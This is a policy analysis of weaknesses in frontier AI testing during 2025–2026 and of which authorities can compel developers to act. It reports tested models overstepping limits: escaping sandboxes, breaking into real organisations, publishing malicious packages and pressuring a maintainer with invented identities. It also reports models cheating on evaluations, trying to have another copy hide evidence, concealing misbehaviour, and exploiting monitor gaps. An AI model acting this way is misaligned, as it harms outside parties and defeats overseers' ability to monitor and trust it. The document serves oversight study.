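The NTSB has waited almost nineteen years for the FAA to require ADS-B In. In 2025 the AI developer OpenAI fixed two security flaws within one business day after a US government institute reported them. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it can change a product for every user at once without waiting for owners to install new parts. Developers have been slower to change how they test their models, and most of the large changes in 2026 came after models under test attacked real organisations.

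*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, private organisations and government institutes test these models for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to exceed their instructions. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can order a developer to change a model, though some European authorities and US state authorities have their own powers.

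An *evaluation gap* is a known limit on how well a test can show whether an AI system is dangerous. It may mislead people about every model tested, unlike a flaw in a product, which the developer can patch.

### Tests with a way out to the internet

Testers measure how well a model can hack by giving it a simulated network to attack, usually inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems. If the sandbox has a way out, the test can harm people outside it. The score may also be wrong, because the model may have found the answer somewhere the testers didn't intend.

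In six of the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs that Anthropic searched, its Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran.

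Developers run these tests so often that even a rate of one in 23,500 led to three break-ins. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

OpenAI (2026) says its test did not give the models direct internet access, but in July they escaped the sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Checking the settings would have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests but probably not those during OpenAI's.

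### Models that recognise a test, or mistake reality for one

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, leading testers to overestimate its safety. METR (2026), a private organisation that evaluates AI models, saw "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but did not publish how often it saw either.

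Anthropic's six runs are a small sample, but some show the opposite mistake, in which a model takes real systems for part of a test. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it kept attacking. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

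One run in six ended as Anthropic would have wanted, though even in that run the model went further than the company liked before stopping. Anthropic noted that the newest model had behaved best, but rightly warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

Both mistakes make test results harder to interpret. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, and one that attacks a stranger's server may have believed the server was part of the test. In the second case, nobody can be sure what the model would do if it knew the server was real.

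### Three scores for one model

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
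| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

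How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is less than 20 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If they discard the four tasks, the model has solved three of the remaining six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

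All three ways of scoring a cheating attempt have drawbacks. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a different skill, although the ability to defeat a test is worrying in itself. Discarding it wastes data, and in this case left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

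### Tasks too short for the strongest models

The shortage of long tasks would make the score unreliable even if no model cheated. Testers can estimate a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*T*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *T* the length of the task in hours, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*.

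Suppose that the longest tasks in a test take 20 hours, and that a model completes 90% of the 5-hour tasks and 80% of the 20-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at about 214 hours. If the model had completed 85% of the 5-hour tasks instead, one more failure in every 20, the curve would be flatter and the estimate would be about 5,000 hours. The testers would have no tasks near either length, so they couldn't check which estimate was closer.

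METR had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its highest estimate was far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable, and the interval around its middle estimate extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. But it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluation is less independent when its own measurement fails and it relies on the developer's figures instead.

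### Flaws that CAISI and AISI reported in 2025

The government institutes' clearest successes so far concern flaws in products. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and software for its user. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a way of misleading the agent itself, and the complete attack worked about half the time. After CAISI reported the attack, OpenAI fixed the flaws in one day.

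While testing OpenAI's safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, the programs that detect prohibited content. OpenAI does not say whether it resolved every report, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate like the NTSB's.

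The arrangement with AISI also changed how OpenAI tested its safeguards. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. They did not tie this work to a single product launch. By the end, attackers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and would probably have set off enough alarms for OpenAI to ban them. So a government tester helped bring about a lasting change without an accident prompting it, at least for one type of risk.

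AISI could do this only because OpenAI chose to give it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their usual restrictions, and access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. Both institutes' agreements with OpenAI were voluntary, and AISI could not have demanded any of this material.

The accounts come from organisations that wanted the partnerships to look successful. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credited its work with security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic thanked both institutes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* for having "materially improved" its security. The one-day repair is better evidence than these compliments because it is more specific, but the timing comes from OpenAI.

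### The incident during AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to approve it. The maintainers refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

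AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools, so its sandbox had not failed. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. But nobody had told the models what they could not do online. OpenAI made the same point in its account of the incident.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages aren't reliable rates of misbehaviour. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts or files that an earlier one had left in public. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. But models also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had the correct instructions.

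AISI isolated the machines and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then promised lasting changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that a model can solve each task in the intended way. It also began auditing its past tests.

UK AISI admitted that it had considered the risk of internet access with earlier models, judged it acceptable, and not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. It could have tightened its own tests at any time without anyone's consent. It acted after the incident, much as the FAA made the DC-10 bulletins compulsory after the Paris crash.

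On 4 August 2026, Axios reported that another outside tester had disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI paused

The developers responded to the summer's incidents by stopping some of their own work.

| Developer | What it paused | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
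| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | From 23 July | Internal and outside tests had restarted by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Most training had restarted by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of its training | Two weeks after the July incident | The largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | After an incident on 20 September | Restarted on 1 October |
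| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn | Still held back on 18 November |

No government finding prompted the first pauses. OpenAI stopped work because its models had hacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped its cybersecurity tests. AISI discovered its own incident five days later.

AISI's findings probably did influence what Anthropic did next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites both its own incidents and AISI's as reasons for new rules on outside testing. The company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to the following practices:

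- Run tests in a hardened sandbox, without internet access by default, and verify the settings each time.
- Have the model look for a way out first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are off limits.
- Monitor each run and stop it if the model breaks those limits.

The rules also address the false statement in Anthropic's own prompts that there was no internet connection. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead. That instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access, whereas a model told that it has no connection may treat everything it finds online as part of the simulation.

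Unlike in aviation, where the regulator sets conditions for the manufacturer, the developer here set conditions for its testers, which it could do because it controlled their access to the models. The developer's conditions are sensible, and AISI had reached similar conclusions about its own work. But a developer with this much control could also impose conditions that make a test less revealing.

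By isolating their tests, developers may have reduced the risk of a break-in but made the results less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and a model without it may appear less capable than it is. An artificial internet may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need a connection, provided that it and the tester can reliably detect and stop runs that exceed their limits.

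### Changes that came before the incidents

Anthropic had acted on some weaknesses earlier in the year, before it knew of any break-in. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks and rewards good results, but the model may learn to get the reward without doing the task. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of this. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from tasks that rewarded cheating to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated those only after they were repaired.

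Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments that encouraged or allowed cheating, to see how they would affect its behavior. It then put the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another AI model imitating the results of each action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

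The comparison between the two versions of one model is good evidence that learning to cheat can make a model more willing to do harm. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's belief that its spring repairs prevented worse incidents, because the company does not know how many faulty environments its production models would otherwise have encountered. Mythos 5 also attacked real systems after the repairs began. Anthropic acknowledges that some faulty environments got through, sometimes because human reviewers dismissed a correct automated warning as a false alarm.

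In the spring the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But it overlooked its tests in this work, especially those that outside partners ran. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring

In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three scores and also warned that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems, because this suggested that the company would also detect worse ones. METR partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models used inside the company.

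Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored every job in which a model could use tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring system from inside the company. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This doesn't mean any agent had used that vulnerability, but METR's reassurance in June had depended partly on a system with serious weaknesses.

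OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the organisations could not say independently what it had removed.

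Private evaluators depend on the developer even more than the NTSB depends on the FAA. The NTSB can publish its criticism of an inadequate reply. But OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions. METR also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

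METR has since taken on much of the work of reviewing the incidents. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood to assess the Hugging Face attack, and AISI said it intended to have METR review its own case. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for an eight-week investigation, which can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information, which is much better access than it had in June. But if METR misses something, there may be nobody else able to notice.

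### Developments since October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, this time outside its cybersecurity tests. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or got around restrictions on data and web access. The company said the practical effects were minimal and these cases were much less serious than the earlier ones. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

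In one case, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the recipient's system flagged the tip as spam, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In another, the model submitted an online form after a tester had told it to stop before that step.

Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal tests until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It abandoned some public tests or moved them offline. It also built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour, which stopped all the reported cases. The tools needed to stop those cases, but doing so is not strong evidence that they work, because the company already knew what the cases looked like. A better test would use failures that the tools' designers had not seen.

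OpenAI had by then built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web where models can practise browsing without reaching any live site. On 20 September a model found a configuration error and got out of this copy, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of its own AI agents look for other ways out.

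Those agents escaped from virtual machines, which are supposed to separate a program from the computer running it, and found a hidden way to communicate with one another. They did not find an easy way to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI said it used the discoveries to strengthen its defences and would keep testing them this way, which is a more lasting change than only correcting the September error. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangements.

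The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in its source code in February without knowing that it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Users could not get the fix in a release for months. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Other developers' models have misbehaved too, including Google's, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

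### Whether a report could have achieved the same

Government findings in 2025 led to product repairs and, in one case, months of repeated testing. In 2026, incidents led to pauses, offline training and much wider monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) attributes the change in approach to the Hugging Face attack, which it says showed the danger of relying on sandboxes alone.

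But some changes were also far more burdensome than others. Repairing two flaws in ChatGPT Agent took a day. The new security standards for research required a lot of engineering work and, OpenAI says, brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Separating the effect of this burden from the effect of an incident would require a case in which a government asked a developer for a burdensome change before anything had gone wrong. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may also have influenced the response to the attacks.

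OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI wants this documentation eventually to resemble a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument used in some other industries to show that a system is acceptably safe. It describes that as an aspiration and is still writing the framework.

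These measures have delayed some work. OpenAI says it is still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needs more time to meet its own standards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Engadget reported that the ban on internet access during frontier training will last until the company believes its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not explained what improvements would be enough.

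## Which authorities can order an AI developer to act on a test result

OpenAI itself decided when to pause its training, and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough to give models internet access again. Whether a public authority could make such decisions for a developer depends on where the developer does business.

This section uses an invented case to compare the legal systems. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion a year sells its models in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. Before each release, it tests how well the new model can hack, in an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet but isn't. Its engineers have known about the open connection for two months. A government tester finds the connection and reports it in writing, which makes it a known design weakness. No model has yet used it to attack anyone. Closing it would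 delay the next release and cost €30 million in all.

### The steps in the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, to take corrective measures. It can also investigate and fine them. The providers' duties under the 2024 AI Act began to apply in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles the cases. Rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes also took effect on 2 August, but the EU postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponement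 doesn't apply to the invented developer, whose duties come from the chapter on general-purpose models.

Article 55 places the heaviest of those duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These providers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Five other articles determine what can happen as a result of the tester's report.

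Article 90 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, online edition) lets a scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). An alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission "may" then use its powers after informing a board of national representatives. It can also act without an alert. The article doesn't require the Commission to answer the panel, so an alert carries less formal weight than an NTSB recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation.

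The next step is a request for information under *Article 91*, which lets the Commission demand the company's documentation, and anything else it needs to assess compliance, by a deadline. The test records would show when the engineers learned of the connection. The first real requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. That title could mislead recipients, because Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies may lawfully ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems. For the models themselves, Article 91 requires providers to supply the information, and the Commission can fine those that don't.

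If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the details. Evaluators may get the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. METR and AISI have had to negotiate for much less access.

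The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models gained it under agreements with the developers. If the Commission applies the rule strictly, it could exclude some of the people who best understand how these tests fail.

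*Article 93* contains the power to require a repair, although it speaks only of measures that the Commission may "request". Since *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply, such a request is a binding fix in the sense used here. The Commission has three kinds of measure to choose from:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
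- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first kind of measure doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on testing and security. So the Commission can ask a company to add a missing copyright policy without first evaluating the model, but it apparently must complete an evaluation and find a serious concern before it can demand a sealed test environment. It could avoid this requirement by fining the company directly for infringing Article 55, or by restricting the model under the third kind of measure, which has no such condition. Both are harsher than asking the company to seal the test environment. The drafters may not have intended this result, and no court has yet ruled on it.

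The fine may reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company acted intentionally or negligently. For the invented developer, the limit is €600 million. Under the inequality from the models of voluntary action, leaving out lawsuits and lost sales, a 5% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make a €30 million repair worthwhile. The actual fine would probably be far lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A €60 million fine would need to be at least 50% likely to have the same effect.

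The company could slow the process. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act sooner. The July regulation allows it to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, based on a *prima facie* finding (one that looks sound at first sight).

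The case would most likely end in an agreement. During talks with the AI Office, the company could offer to close the connection, and the Commission could make that commitment binding and drop the matter. If the company broke its commitment, the Commission could reopen the case. ACUS recommended the same approach to recalls in 1984.

### What the code of practice adds

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show they are meeting their duties. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate for that purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta didn't, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

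A company that signs the code promises to write a safety framework, to send the AI Office a report on a new model before release and to report serious incidents within fixed periods. The invented developer would have to describe in its report how it tested the model. If it described the test environment as isolated, it would be giving a regulator false information. A company that hasn't signed still has the duties in the Act, but must find its own way to show that it meets them. Signing is voluntary, but the code has some legal effect because the Commission takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

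### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in "real world conditions". That phrase was meant mainly for planned trials, such as trying a new system in a hospital. Its drafters may not have considered a hacking test that reaches a stranger's server by mistake.

The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say the current rules don't apply to the testing phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this, saying the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*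 (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as raising the same issue.

Regnier's reading helps in those cases, because the models attacked outside organisations. It is less useful for the invented developer, which has a dangerous test environment but hasn't lost control of anything. Read literally, his condition would prevent the Commission from acting on an unreleased model until it escaped.

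The Act could cover the case in other ways. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The developer may also have used the same environment to test models it already sells in Europe, and Article 55 clearly applies to those models' evaluations. To sell the new model, it will need an evaluation that meets the Act's standard. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin similarly told AFP that developers must have addressed the safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. The Commission's position is therefore strongest just before release, as the FDA's is with medical devices, and weakest during the months of testing when an open connection is most dangerous.

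### What the Commission has done since August

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel them to say more.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler, the 29th according to Mondaq). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that requests on safety and security went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, and that requests on copyright and training data went to about 20. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but it may have used the total for all the requests, which AFP gives as "over 30". The Commission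 enclosed guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model.

The safety requests cover the weakness in the invented case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said in September that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether models are becoming harder to monitor.

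The Commission was still collecting facts on 6 November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In its new questions, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

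Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission has mainly used its power to request information. Virkkunen said that first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. That order is reasonable for a new regulator, and any evaluation would have to stand up in court. But the companies had paused, repaired and restarted much of their training before the requests arrived in November, so the requests can hardly have caused those changes.

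Staffing will limit how much more the Commission can do. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AFP later put the office's total staff at about 125. Benifei says this is nowhere near enough.

### Federal agreements in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. CAISI, the government's main tester, belongs to a standards agency with no authority over developers. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. If CAISI had found the open connection, it could have told the developer and offered to help close it, or informed other agencies, but the developer could have carried on testing regardless.

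The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would add little in this case because it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and AP reported that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A competent auditor might well discover an environment with an open connection, and directors who received the report would find it harder to claim ignorance.

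The Federal Trade Commission can obtain a binding order against a company for deceptive statements, so a developer that told customers its tests were isolated could face one if they were not. A developer that said nothing would be less likely to face an order, which gives companies a reason to publish less about their tests.

The US government has strong powers over who may use a model. AFP reported that US export-control orders held up the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos for months, and an EU official said it could happen again. The orders restricted access to the model but didn't require anyone to fix it, and they delayed testing that might have found weaknesses to fix.

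The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Lawmakers had already proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let developers shut down a model facing severe risks. But Trump opposes regulating the industry, and a bill would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

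### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table lists what each of these American arrangements requires.

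| Arrangement | Disclosure | Outside audit | Repair | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No legal duty | No | No | 2024 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Promised, with no penalty | No | September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Only what the developer's own framework promises | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | Only what the developer's own framework promises | January 2027 |

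SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The effect on the invented developer depends on what its framework promises. If it promises isolated tests, the developer is breaking its own rules, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general has a much harder case if the framework promises only "appropriate" security. A careful company therefore has an incentive to keep its framework vague, although investors, customers and journalists can read it and may object. The company also may not make a materially false or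 misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would probably have broken that rule if it had described the environment as sealed after its engineers found the connection.

The open connection alone wouldn't trigger an incident report. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a model that broke into a company's database during a test and hurt nobody might fall outside it. New York's ordinary deadline will be 72 hours. The state will also create an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

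An engineer may be the most likely person to report the matter to an authority. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel. Either would let an official learn about the connection before the company disclosed it.

Even then, a fine alone would rarely persuade the developer to make the repair, because a $1 million penalty is a small fraction of the repair's cost. A state could count several violations, and a public lawsuit might hurt sales, but the fine is a weaker incentive than the EU's.

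Legislators in California and New York have tried to go further by prohibiting the release of unsafe models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and would have required yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The New York bill contained a similar prohibition when the legislature passed it in 2025, but the state removed it during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Both states settled for disclosure laws. Those laws could face court challenges too, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws.

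### The United Kingdom

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has given it no powers of its own. When the government set it up in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. AISI tests models with developers' permission. If it had found the open connection, it could have advised the company, warned ministers and, subject to any confidentiality agreement, published its findings.

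Other British authorities have powers that might happen to apply. If the test environment held people's personal data, the Information Commissioner could order the company to protect it. If a model used the connection to break into a British computer, the police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act, but they would have to show that a person had the necessary intent. Neither could require the company to isolate its tests just because they were dangerous.

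In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would create an AI authority and provide for accredited outsiders to audit businesses that develop or use AI. The bill would be more likely to uncover the open connection than to force anyone to close it, and private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

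### Public replies and a register of findings

A law could require developers to respond publicly to a government tester's findings by a deadline. This would be a modest change, and experience with the NTSB and English coroners suggests that companies would often only describe what they already do. It would still improve on the current situation, where OpenAI has not said how many of AISI's reports it resolved.

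The NTSB's 90 days would be too long, since a developer may release several models in that time. A better rule would give the company a few days to say whether it accepts the finding and what it has done to limit the danger, and perhaps a month to answer in full. For the open connection, the company might first reply that it has disconnected the environment until it can make the repair.

Publishing a finding could help attackers exploit a flaw in a product, but the risk is much smaller for an unsealed test environment, which the developer can disconnect at once. Software researchers already handle this problem by telling the maker first and publishing the technical details later. A register of findings could work the same way. It could list the date, the developer, the general type of weakness and its status, and keep the details confidential until the repair was complete.

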